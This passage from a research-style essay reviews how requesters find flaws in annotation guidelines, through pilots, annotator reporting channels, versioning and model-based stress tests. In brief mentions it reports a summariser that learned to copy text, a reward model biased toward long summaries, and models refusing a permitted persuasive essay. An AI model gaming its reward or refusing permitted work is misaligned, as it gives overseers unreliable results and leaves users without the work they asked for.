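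A much simpler approach is to let a few people try the task and comment on it. In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017) had seven experienced requesters each design three tasks, show them to a handful of workers and revise them. The requesters later compared results from the two versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 51 comparisons and the original in 31. About half of the workers' comments concerned the interface and accessibility, such as broken parts of the task, rather than the rules for judging items.

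*TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) uses software instead of workers to find problems in draft instructions. The software checks for 19 kinds of ambiguity, including missing units, unexplained abbreviations and place names that could refer to several places. The requester decides whether to act on each warning. Twenty novices wrote three tasks each and received 330 warnings in total, of which they found 154 useful. Twelve of the 15 warnings about missing units were useful, but only one of the 14 about contradictions was.

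In a test with 439 workers, the revised instructions raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.58. Manam and colleagues describe this as 1.58 times more accurate, which overstates the improvement, because if half the answers had been correct before, about 61% would be correct afterwards. They also did not have anyone revise instructions without the software, so some of the improvement may come from writing a second draft. The comparison of prototype tasks has the same weakness.

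| Method | Who finds the problem | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| *In Search of Ambiguity* | Workers searching for examples | Requester, before labelling |
| WingIt | Workers doing the task | Workers by guessing, or the requester by reply |
| Sprout | Workers reviewing disputed items | Requester, before labelling |
| Revolt | Workers whose labels conflict | Requester, after labelling |
| Prototype tasks | Workers trying a small sample | Requester, before labelling |
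| TaskLint | Software | Requester, before labelling |

### Trials on harder work

An annotator can find a dog or a release date in seconds, but may need hours to write a rubric. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) describes a task closer to current AI work. For about a year from May 2024, IBM researchers had two groups of annotators create challenging conversations for testing chatbots that base their answers on retrieved documents. The annotators had to ask a series of connected questions, find the passages that supported each answer, and correct the chatbot's mistakes.

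One group worked for IBM and could talk directly to the researchers. The other worked for an outside annotation service, and all instructions and feedback passed through its representative. The group in direct contact spent more time on the task and produced better conversations, but fewer of them and with less variety.

Direct contact may well have helped, but the groups differed in other ways. IBM's own annotators earned an hourly wage, while the outside group had financial incentives for each task, which gave them good reason to work faster. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore can't show how much of the difference came from communication. In a stronger test, researchers would give two similar groups the same difficult task and the same pay, but revise the guidelines in response to only one group's questions.

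Some companies already involve annotators in this way. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of data for self-driving cars, one interviewee described testing guidelines with annotators and refining them in response. Another said that tool developers, annotators and product owners meet before settling the requirements. These interviews don't measure the effect of involving annotators early.

### "Flag medical advice"

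Suppose a requester wants to train a filter that adds a warning to a chatbot's replies when they contain medical advice. The draft guideline is "Flag the reply if it gives medical advice." Before labelling starts, the requester pays a dozen annotators to search old conversations for replies where this guideline leaves it unclear whether to flag them.

| Reply | Annotator's tag | Requester's ruling |
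|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen reduces inflammation | General facts | Do not flag |
| Try going to bed earlier (to a user who has felt exhausted for a month) | Lifestyle tips | Flag if the user has mentioned a symptom |
| You should ask your doctor about that | Referrals | Do not flag |
| Half a tablet is enough for a spaniel | Animals | Do not flag |
| A doctor in a short story prescribes morphine | Fiction | Do not flag |

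The annotators couldn't have settled all of these themselves. A company that runs a service for pet owners, for instance, might want the opposite ruling on the spaniel. The requester now rewrites the guideline:

> Flag a reply if it advises someone what to do about a person's symptom, illness, injury or medicine. Include tips on sleep, food and exercise if the user has mentioned a symptom. Do not flag general facts, fiction, advice about animals, or replies that only suggest seeing a doctor.

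Several annotators who didn't take part in the search then label 100 new replies. They disagree about "That mole sounds harmless", which doesn't advise the user to do anything. The requester decides that the reply could stop someone from getting a mole checked, and extends the first sentence to cover replies that judge how serious a problem is. The annotators label another 100 replies without a major dispute, and the main work begins.

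### Problems that a search for unclear cases misses

Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain and the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor next week. Under the revised guideline, annotators shouldn't flag this reply, because it only suggests seeing a doctor. Annotators who followed the rule would all agree on the label, and nobody would submit the reply as an unclear case. Yet the reply badly needs a warning, because the user may need an ambulance.

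The requester can find this flaw only by asking annotators which replies the rule gets wrong, as well as which ones it leaves open. A nurse could easily answer that. Similarly, OpenAI asked the developers who screened SWE-bench whether the tests would reject valid solutions.

Other problems appear only across thousands of labels. If nearly all the flagged replies named a medicine, the filter might learn to look for medicines and miss the reply about the mole. Each label would be correct, so the search and a pilot of 100 replies would probably both miss the imbalance. To find it, the requester would have to count what the full dataset contained, as OpenAI's researchers eventually did with refusals.

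A pilot can also hide the effects of pay. Annotators who earn an hourly wage for finding difficult cases have good reason to read carefully. If the main project then pays a few cents per reply, they may stop checking whether the user mentioned a symptom earlier in the conversation. Annotators can complain about pay in an open comment box, as they did in the trial of prototype tasks, but not when they are asked only for unclear examples. The requester could run the last pilot round at the same rates and time limits as the main work and compare its labels with those from the earlier rounds.

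## Channels for reporting problems while labelling is under way

Some faults appear only after the pilot. In 2019, the OpenAI team whose summariser learned to copy also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Labellers read four continuations and chose the happiest. Under the instructions, they had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and not choose it, even if it was cheerful.

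A change to the code then introduced a bug that reversed the reward. As Ziegler and colleagues explain, this would usually have produced incoherent text. Training should maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from natural language, so reversing the whole sum would have rewarded drift. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and for the penalty the two reversals cancelled out. With β as the strength of the penalty, the effect was:

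- intended reward: score − β × drift
- reward with the bug: −score − β × drift

GPT-2 kept writing fluent English, but training now pushed it towards whatever labellers liked least. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

Meanwhile, labellers kept choosing between continuations that grew steadily worse. A labeller who saw four obscene continuations of an ordinary scene could tell that something was wrong. The instructions ruled out all four, so she had no valid answer. But she couldn't see the code or stop the run, and she may not have known whether the researchers wanted such text, which companies do collect to build filters.

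Careful labelling probably made the problem worse. New labels soon reached the reward model, so accurate choices improved its estimate of what people disliked, and the reversed reward trained GPT-2 to produce it. The usual check on labellers wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because Scale took its gold questions from the original model's writing, and a labeller could have kept answering them correctly all night.

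### When a labeller can stop the run

Ziegler and colleagues write that a mechanism like Toyota's andon cord could have prevented the incident by letting any labeller stop the training. In a Toyota factory, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the assembly line to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. The researchers proposed the idea in one sentence and did not test it.

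A false alarm would waste computer time and leave people idle. Suppose 50 labellers are working overnight, and each decides independently whether to pull the cord. If each has a 0.5% chance of pulling it for no good reason, and a single pull stops the run, there will be a false alarm on 22% of nights. Requiring three pulls reduces that to 0.2%. A fault as obvious as the reversed reward would still have a 99.9% chance of stopping the run, even if each labeller had only a 20% chance of pulling the cord in response.

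If researchers checked a problem only after three annotators had reported it, they would miss an outdated dosage in the guidelines that only two pharmacists among the 50 annotators had noticed. Somebody has to read the pharmacists' report and check it, and most of the labelling can continue in the meantime.

Researchers need time between labelling and training to read what labellers have reported. OpenAI found that drops in label quality often went unnoticed until a training run had ended, and planned to collect labels in batches in future. Holding each batch for a few days before training would give researchers that time.

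### From a report to a corrected label

Two guides written inside companies describe how to handle such reports. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, by Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), collects advice from more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, by Greene (2021) of Adobe, grades vendors' practices in 15 areas as excellent, good, poor or unacceptable. Both draw on experience, not experiments, and reflect the views of people who order or manage labelling.

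The medical advice project can show how their recommendations fit together. Suppose a nurse notices that its rule exempting replies that only suggest seeing a doctor also exempts one that tells a user with crushing chest pain to go next week.

1. The nurse presses a report button next to the reply, chooses "the rule gives a bad result" from a short menu and adds a sentence of explanation. The software attaches the reply and the version number of her guidelines. If she needs an answer before she can label the reply, she sets it aside and carries on with others, as Tseng and colleagues recommend.
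2. A coordinator groups her report with any others about the same rule and sends it to someone who can act on it. Unclear or mistaken rules go to the owner of the guidelines, unreadable items to whoever selects the data, and complaints about time limits to whoever sets them.
3. The owner makes a ruling. Tseng and colleagues want one person to own the guidelines so that they stay consistent, and suggest telling annotators how long an answer will take, such as 24 hours. In this case, the owner agrees that the reply needs a warning.
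4. The owner adds an exception for symptoms that need urgent care and gives the guidelines a new version number.
5. Annotators relabel the replies that the change affects.
6. The owner tells the nurse what has changed, and sends everyone the new rule in writing with the date it takes effect. If the owner had rejected her report, she would get the reason.

Tseng and colleagues distinguish between updates, which clarify a rule without contradicting it, and modifications, which can make earlier labels invalid. They want everyone responsible for the project to approve a modification, because correcting or discarding old labels costs time and money. Greene gives his top grade to vendors that use semantic versioning, a system from software in which the first number changes when a new version is incompatible with the old one. A clarification might take the guidelines from version 1.0 to 1.1, while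 the change prompted by the nurse's report would take them to 2.0.

Greene also wants vendors to record which version of the instructions each label was made under. Suppose annotators have labelled 30,000 replies under version 1.0, and 4% of those replies only suggest seeing a doctor. If the requester can search for those 1,200 replies, checking them at 30 seconds each will take ten hours, compared with 250 hours for all 30,000. Without version numbers, the requester might not know which labels were made under the old rule.

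Some requesters try to avoid this by writing guidelines that cover everything. Greene rates a vendor's insistence on such guidelines as poor. An expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues warned that trying to remove all ambiguity from driving data in advance, without later updates, led to more disagreement and rework.

If annotators work through a vendor, the contract may not make anyone responsible for passing their reports on to the requester. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a card that sets out the terms of an annotation project before labelling starts. The card includes a feedback procedure, a review schedule and version control for the guidelines. A vendor that had agreed to such a card would find it harder to treat reports as a nuisance.

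### Which flaws each channel can carry

For *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that finds and outlines objects in pictures, the researchers answered the labelling vendor's questions about difficult cases in a shared spreadsheet. They also met the vendor weekly, kept a chat thread open and often added new cases to the guidelines. Greene would grade the spreadsheet as poor because it separates each question from the item that prompted it. But it does leave a record, and the researchers credit the whole arrangement with reducing repeated errors.

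*MENLO* (2025), which rated how natural AI answers sounded in 47 languages, gave its expert annotators two or three live question sessions a week and surveyed them after each task about patterns they had noticed. Annotators hired through a vendor had one session a week. Both groups could use a log for difficult questions about the guidelines. The surveys are a useful addition because an annotator may notice a model repeating an odd mistake but have no question to ask about it.

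A button works better for problems with a single item. Annotators for *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in Urdu, could flag a question under one of five categories whether or not they had chosen an answer. The organisers demonstrated each category on real questions beforehand and told annotators not to flag a question just because they had corrected a typing error. Reviewers then resolved the flagged questions.

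| Channel | Carries well | Carries badly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct chat with researchers | Ambiguity, and bad rules that need discussion | Complaints that annotators don't want to sign |
| Question log | Ambiguity and recurring odd cases | Urgent faults, and bad rules that nobody finds unclear |
| Flag button | Impossible items, and rules that fail on the item in view | Patterns across many items |
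| Paid reporting time | Specification errors, which take time to explain | Anything annotators are afraid to report |
| Elected representatives | Perverse incentives, such as short time limits | Quick questions about single items |
| Power to halt | Sudden faults that everyone can see | Rare or subtle flaws |

The other channels are more useful when annotators are paid for the time they spend reporting, since reporting otherwise costs them money. Greene gives the top grade to vendors that let annotators ask questions inside the labelling software and pay them for the time. In the experiment with deliberately ambiguous search tasks, Manam and Quinn paid 40 cents a task, plus 10 cents for a clarification that matched what the requester wanted, 5 cents for a relevant one that didn't and nothing for an irrelevant one. This meant workers earned something for noticing a problem even if they guessed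 the wrong solution. Workers also suggested more clarifications when the requester was there to answer, an average of 2.7 compared with 1.9.

Elected representatives can raise complaints without revealing who made them, and they solve the problem of 200 annotators each waiting for somebody else to speak up. They are probably the best channel for complaints about time limits and unfair rejections, which annotators may not want to make alone. However, like the workers in the Data Workers' Inquiry, representatives might give pay and conditions much higher priority than an ambiguous label.

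Chat is less suitable for projects that need independent opinions. Tseng and colleagues would discourage questions on such projects and discuss problems after annotators have finished a certain number of items. This protects the labels already made, but a bad rule stays in force until the discussion.

### OpenAI's second attempt at summaries

After building a summariser that copied text, OpenAI worked much more closely with its labellers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how the researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed disagreements with a few labellers before writing instructions for a larger group. Questions from the first few labellers became a list of frequently asked questions in one set of instructions. Labellers could raise concerns about a question on the labelling website, and they had a shared chat room, office hours with the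 researchers and occasional one-to-one video calls. All of them earned an hourly wage.

Labellers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew what the summary was meant to convey.

Agreement between labellers and researchers was much higher than in the first project. The raw figures aren't comparable, because labellers chose from four summaries in 2019 and two in 2020, but kappa can correct for agreement by chance.

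| Who agreed | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

In 2019 the labellers agreed with the researchers far less than the researchers agreed with each other, but by 2020 the gap had disappeared. The chat room can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had also changed how it hired, trained and paid labellers, it had dismissed the weakest, and the summaries came from a different model. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so discussion can produce agreement whether or not the agreed answer is right.

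Some flaws arose during training, so labellers in the chat room could not have reported them. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When an edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model had learned a stronger bias towards long summaries than the labellers had.

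Close contact was expensive. The project took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a significant amount of the researchers', which is partly why OpenAI didn't pay for an equally large set of human-written summaries to compare the method with. The company still kept the approach for later projects. Labellers for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) could respond when a second labeller criticised their work, which gives an expert some protection against a reviewer who knows less about the subject. They could also comment on other people's summaries that they had to build on.

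Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the InstructGPT labellers, and the 19 who replied said they appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. But only about half of the labellers replied, and they were answering their employers.

### Seven annotators with a direct line and forty without

A year-long IBM study by Rosenthal and colleagues comes closest to comparing a direct channel with an indirect one. Seven annotators contacted the researchers directly by chat, email and video call, and got immediate, personal replies. The other 40 went through a representative, who met the researchers weekly, received the researchers' answers in a batch and decided how to pass them on. The table gives the results, counting one question and its answer as a turn.

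| | Direct contact | Behind a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 7 | 40 |
| Average turns per conversation, pilot | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Average turns per conversation, main task | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Average answers the annotator corrected, main task | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |
| Conversations created during the study | about 1,500 | about 5,000 |

In the pilot, both groups started with short conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The researchers asked both for harder ones. They discussed this with the group of seven in meetings, but sent new instructions to the group of 40 through the representative. The groups diverged only after this. If experience or age alone explained the difference, some of it should have appeared in the pilot.

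Pay is harder to rule out as an explanation. The seven were paid by the hour, so they earned more for longer conversations, while the 40 earned a fixed fee for each accepted conversation, whatever its length. This difference would have mattered little in the pilot, when nobody was writing long conversations, but much more once the researchers asked for harder ones. The seven also had a second small trial, with live feedback, before the main task.

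The groups also differed in experience and age. Five of the seven had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 vendor annotators who answered a survey had less than three. Six of the seven were over 60, and none of the 24 were. The seven also reviewed both groups' conversations and may have preferred their own group's. Rosenthal and colleagues checked whether software had independently found fault with the vendor group's work. It had commented on 74% of the conversations that the reviewers rejected, but also on 60% of those they accepted, which is only weak evidence against such a preference.

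The 69% acceptance rate overstates the vendor group's performance in one respect, because the vendor's own staff had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations before IBM's review. If the reviewed conversations were typical of those the vendor kept, only about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks. The acceptance rate is also an incomplete measure of quality, since reviewers accepted 72% of conversations written entirely by a language model, which drew on a much narrower range of sources.

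The direct group produced fewer conversations mostly because it was smaller. It produced about 214 per person, compared with 125 in the vendor group, even though its conversations each took longer. The study doesn't report how many hours each person worked, so these figures don't show that the direct group's seven members were more productive.

Mistakes that persisted without the channel are better evidence for it. All seven described the steps of the task in the right order, but three of the ten vendor annotators who had created more than 100 conversations each still got it wrong. A researcher who talked to them regularly would probably have noticed.

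The researchers never received comments on their training materials from the vendor's annotators. But the seven annotators they employed directly had already raised many of the problems that appeared in the vendor group's early conversations. The researchers used the seven's comments to improve the guidelines and video tutorials for the other 40. A requester who can't speak to a vendor's workforce could do the same by employing a few annotators directly on the same task.

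Such a group won't experience everything the larger one does. Two of the seven complained about how much they had to read, while none of the vendor's annotators did in the survey. The vendor's annotators may have read less, since they reported reading fewer passages per turn on average. Someone paid by the hour wouldn't discover that a fee per conversation encourages people to skip the reading.

### How pilots report mistakes

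Aviation has had a national reporting system for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend, but controllers expected pilots to keep clear of high ground themselves. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the mistake and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

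The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over licences, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details, add reports to a public database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

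NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people in aviation trust the arrangement. The number of accidents the reports have prevented is hard to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

A labelling project could likewise separate receiving reports from punishing people. Someone with no say in suspensions would receive annotators' reports and remove the names before passing the reports to the requester. An annotator who realised that she had misapplied a rule to 400 items could then admit it without losing her pay. Removing names works less well on a small project where, for example, only two pharmacists could have written a report about a dosage.

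### Overload, abuse and mistaken reports

Grouping duplicate reports can make a busy channel manageable. Suppose 600 reports arrive in a week, 540 about 20 familiar questions and 60 about something new. A coordinator who reads three reports on each familiar question and all 60 new ones will read 120. At five minutes each, that takes ten hours instead of 50, though a person or software must first sort the reports. Ranking problems only by the number of complaints would save more time but put the pharmacists' report at the bottom.

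The form of a channel also affects how much irrelevant material it collects. In Manam and Quinn's experiment, workers who could ask questions asked mostly about real ambiguities. Workers who could edit the instructions also rephrased sentences and corrected grammar, and the number of edits exceeded the number of questions. A small payment for each useful report may encourage trivial ones, so requesters should refuse to pay for those, as Manam and Quinn did.

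Letting annotators skip items can leave too few difficult ones in the finished dataset. If 5% of items are difficult, and annotators skip 60% of those but none of the easy ones, difficult items will make up only about 2% of the finished dataset. Requesters can prevent this by sending skipped items to someone with more time or expertise. They could also look into why one annotator skips far more than others, but a high rate isn't proof of laziness. A nurse, for example, may recognise problems in medical questions that other annotators answer without hesitation.

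Annotators' reports can also be wrong. An annotator may have misread the rule, or may want it to reflect her own opinion on something the requester is entitled to decide. She may be right about one item but overestimate how often the problem occurs. Before changing the chest pain rule, the owner could check 100 randomly chosen replies that only suggest seeing a doctor. If six involved urgent symptoms, the true share would probably be between 2% and 13%, or roughly 25 to 150 of the 1,200 replies. The owner could then decide whether to relabel all 1,200 or only search them for urgent symptoms.

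A mistaken report can still reveal a problem with the wording. If 30 annotators object to something that a rule doesn't say, the owner should rewrite the rule and check the labels made under it, because other annotators may have misread it in the same way and applied it without complaint.

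## Finding guideline flaws without asking annotators

A requester can also look for flaws without waiting for annotators to report them, by searching the labels for patterns or having language models test the guidelines. Reporting a problem takes annotators time and sometimes loses them work, whereas the requester already owns the labels. A count across a whole dataset can reveal faults that no annotator could see, such as the shortage of low-rated refusals in OpenAI's safety data. Models can apply a draft rule to thousands of cases in a day, and they don't risk losing pay by flagging problems with it.

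Models also apply guidelines well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with three PhD students on tasks from 14 political science studies. Each labelled the same 100 texts per study from the same codebook, without discussion. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and crowd workers did much worse. A model that applies a codebook as a careful person would may well have trouble with the same rules.

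### Which labels people confuse

An agreement score gives one number for a whole dataset. Counting which pairs of labels annotators disagree over is more useful. Suppose two annotators disagree about 100 tweets, and in 80 cases one chose "negative" and the other "neutral". Careless slips would probably involve "positive" more often, so the requester should reread the rule that separates negative from neutral.

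*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines how three native speakers labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The annotators worked in eight batches and mostly confused negative with neutral. Two of them drifted into runs of identical labels, as people do when they stop reading closely. Agreement (kappa) was 0.98 when annotators labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. The 0.98 is poor evidence that the guidelines were clear, because clear guidelines should produce the same labels regardless of timing. Annotators who label the same tweet that close together may be comparing notes.

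These counts show where people disagree but not why. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain how they decided whether one statement followed from another. Their reasons differed considerably from those linguists had proposed for such disagreements. Annotators were often judging different parts of the same statement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, the researchers struggled to assess labels because they didn't know which words the annotators had focused on. They concluded that the guidelines had to specify whether implied opinions counted.

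### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labelling can also separate random error from stable differences between people. The requester compares how often annotators match their own earlier labels with how often they match each other.

If two annotators differ only through random slips, each should agree with the other about as often as with her own earlier labels. For example, if each picks the wrong one of two labels 5% of the time, both agreement rates will be 90.5%. If they match their own earlier labels 90.5% of the time but each other's only 75%, slips can't explain the gap, and they probably have different private rules or values. If they also match their own earlier labels only 75% of the time, they may be guessing, tired or careless, unless the changed answers cluster on one kind of item.

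In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were in form and in meaning on a five-point scale. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. When annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, they repeated their exact rating in 18 of 24 cases for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. They were therefore about as consistent with themselves on meaning as on form, but differed more from each other on meaning. Each annotator may have had their own settled idea of what "similar meaning" meant, though 24 repeats are too few to be sure.

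Changes in one person's labels can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert labelled three Sumerian myths twice, months apart, each time dividing them into segments and giving each segment one of seven causal functions. The expert divided the text in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently. Both readings went through much the same functions but started them one step apart, so the labelling scheme may not have settled where one function ends and the next begins. A requester who treated these changes as random error would miss this possible flaw.

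Perfect consistency doesn't prove that a rule is good either. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, the only annotator matched earlier decisions at least 99.3% of the time. The paper acknowledges that a second annotator might have applied the scheme differently, and that consistency is easiest on repeated phrases.

Asking annotators is sometimes the quickest way to explain a pattern in their labels. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), a statistical model of individual raters suggested that two had labelled inconsistently. When the researchers asked them about their practice, both said they had undergone clinical retraining.

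In a more elaborate method, annotators reconsider their reasons. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) describes an earlier project in which four experts labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. The experts then read everyone's explanations and judged which were valid. A label counted as a mistake if the expert who gave it no longer accepted her own reasons for it, and as a legitimate difference if she still did.

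Zuo and colleagues had language models do both steps. The experts had found reasons for an average of 1.76 of the three possible labels, but the models found reasons for nearly all three and then had to filter them. With this filtering, removing the errors the models found improved a trained model more than removing those the experts found. However, this method looks for labels that nobody can defend, so it can miss labels that follow a bad rule, which an annotator can defend by citing the rule.

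### Six models and a tutoring codebook

Disagreement between models can also point to weak rules. In the half of the political science tasks on which the PhD students agreed more, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 7.5% of the time on texts the students labelled unanimously and 25% of the time on texts that split them. The gap was similar for the other tasks. The three students, who had written the paper, then clarified one codebook and labelled the same texts again. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, though thinking hard about the rules probably helped too. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

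In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to decide where experts should spend their time. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook of 29 teaching moves for transcripts of online maths tutoring. The researchers started from the experts' first version and tried to improve it faster.

1. Six models from different companies used the first version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors.
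2. Software scored the disagreement on each remark, from 0 if all six models chose the same label to 1 if all six chose different ones. A five-to-one split scored 0.25 and an even split between two labels 0.39.
3. The experts gave their views in one of three ways. They edited a model's proposed revisions, answered its questions about unclear rules, or labelled 60 disputed remarks each and explained their choices.
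4. A model used the questions and answers, or the labels and explanations, to rewrite the codebook. The six models then labelled another 4,032 remarks with each version, and the researchers compared the results with labels the experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Labels matching the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| First version | not given | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
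| Experts edited a model's revisions (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

The model working alone could detect an unclear boundary but couldn't determine which side the experts wanted. Crowd workers had the same difficulty when they guessed what a requester meant. Answering the questions was hard work, but both experts gave this method the top score for raising important distinctions they hadn't considered. They had already discussed the codebook for six months, so this is good evidence that models can help find gaps that experts miss.

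The comparison with 300 hours is less impressive than it looks. The experts tried the short processes after finishing the long one, so they started those three hours with what they had learned over six months. The test also measured how well models could use each codebook, and a version rewritten by a model may suit models better than people. The experts didn't revise labels they had already agreed on, so some of the test labels may contradict the final version of their codebook.

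The study also doesn't show how much the models' disagreement contributed. Experts didn't explain randomly chosen remarks for comparison, so their explanations might have helped almost as much without using the models to choose the remarks. The labels the models disagreed on most improved the most, which is encouraging, but those labels also had the most room to improve.

### Stress-testing written rules

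Models can also write difficult cases for a set of rules before anyone labels real data. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI intended partly as guidelines for AI trainers.

The researchers began with 150,000 random pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that put the two values in conflict. One request, for example, was for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. Variations on these requests brought the total to more than 410,000. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. Three models then judged whether answers from OpenAI's five models complied with the Model Spec.

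If five quite different answers to a request all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests over which OpenAI's models had strongly disagreed. Across narrower bands of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% to 9.7% as disagreement increased.

The researchers read some of these cases and found real conflicts. For instance, the instruction to assume good intentions could clash with safety rules when a request might serve either research or harm. Disagreement between the judges also revealed an ambiguity that OpenAI could resolve with one sentence in its guidelines. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and OpenAI's model had complied. One judge thought the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy, while another passed the answer because it contained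 no false statements.

The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers combined their verdicts. All five models failed on 9.7% of the most divisive requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues don't estimate how many of these cases came from faulty rules. All five models can also break a sound rule because their training failed to teach it.

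Searching for disagreement between models would have missed one of the researchers' own examples, in which all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers point out that the Model Spec declares no topic off limits and tells models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. The refusals might instead reflect its rules on accuracy. Either way, the judges flagged the conflict even though all the models had refused.

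### Applying a rubric and judging one

A model that scores answers against a rubric could in principle also object to the rubric. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They gave 18 models 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and either a research report or a record of an AI agent's programming work, and asked whether the work met the criterion. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for criteria the work met and one for criteria it didn't, so a judge that passes everything gets 50%.

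The best model scored 94.7 on research reports, compared with 94.5 for people. On programming, the best model scored 89.4, compared with 90.5 for people. Human labelling took about 500 hours, so using models would save a lot of time.

But the researchers had already removed the criteria they considered ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 6% of the total. One type required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. The study therefore shows that models can apply sound criteria, but not whether they would recognise unsound ones. A judge with a perfect score would still pass the cover letter with the invented nursing career. Failing it for the invention would mean adding a requirement that the rubric didn't contain, which the study counted as an error and found to be common.

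Models are weaker at working out what a rubric should contain. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, using rubrics written either by the models or by people. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics. The models' rubrics tended to omit requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs in which the worse answer was often longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work. The weakness still matters for checking guidelines, because clear rules are often wrong due to an unstated requirement.

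### What each method can find

| Flaw | Patterns in the labels | Models | Annotators' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | People swap the same two labels, unless they share a private rule | Disagreement and questions lead experts to unclear rules | Which words were unclear, and how the annotator decided |
| Impossibility | The same person changes her answer | Can flag missing context, with many false alarms | Which items nobody could judge, if there is a way to say so |
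| Specification error | Usually nothing, because the labels are consistent | Can find rules that conflict, but often miss unstated requirements | Rules that give a bad result on the item in view |
| Perverse incentive | Haste and runs of identical labels | Not tested | The cause, if the annotator dares to report it |

Counting which labels people swap is the cheapest method, since the labels already exist. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the labelling cost. Labels from models are also cheap, but experts still have to examine the disputed cases, which took the two tutoring experts about six hours in total. The stress test required nearly five million answers to find the interesting ones. A useful report from an annotator might cost only ten minutes' pay, but a requester can't rely on getting one.

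Models can raise a lot of false alarms. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of Reddit comments, including 34 that he thought were impossible to label without reading the rest of the discussion. GPT-5 looked up the discussion for 28 of those 34, but also for 78 comments that didn't need it, so only 26% of its look-ups were necessary. When Hartmann told it to be more cautious, 56% of its look-ups were necessary, but it missed 20 of the 34. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models flagged stray formatting and rounded numbers as errors. Annotators also raise false alarms, though most of the workers who searched for unclear dog pictures found plausible ones.

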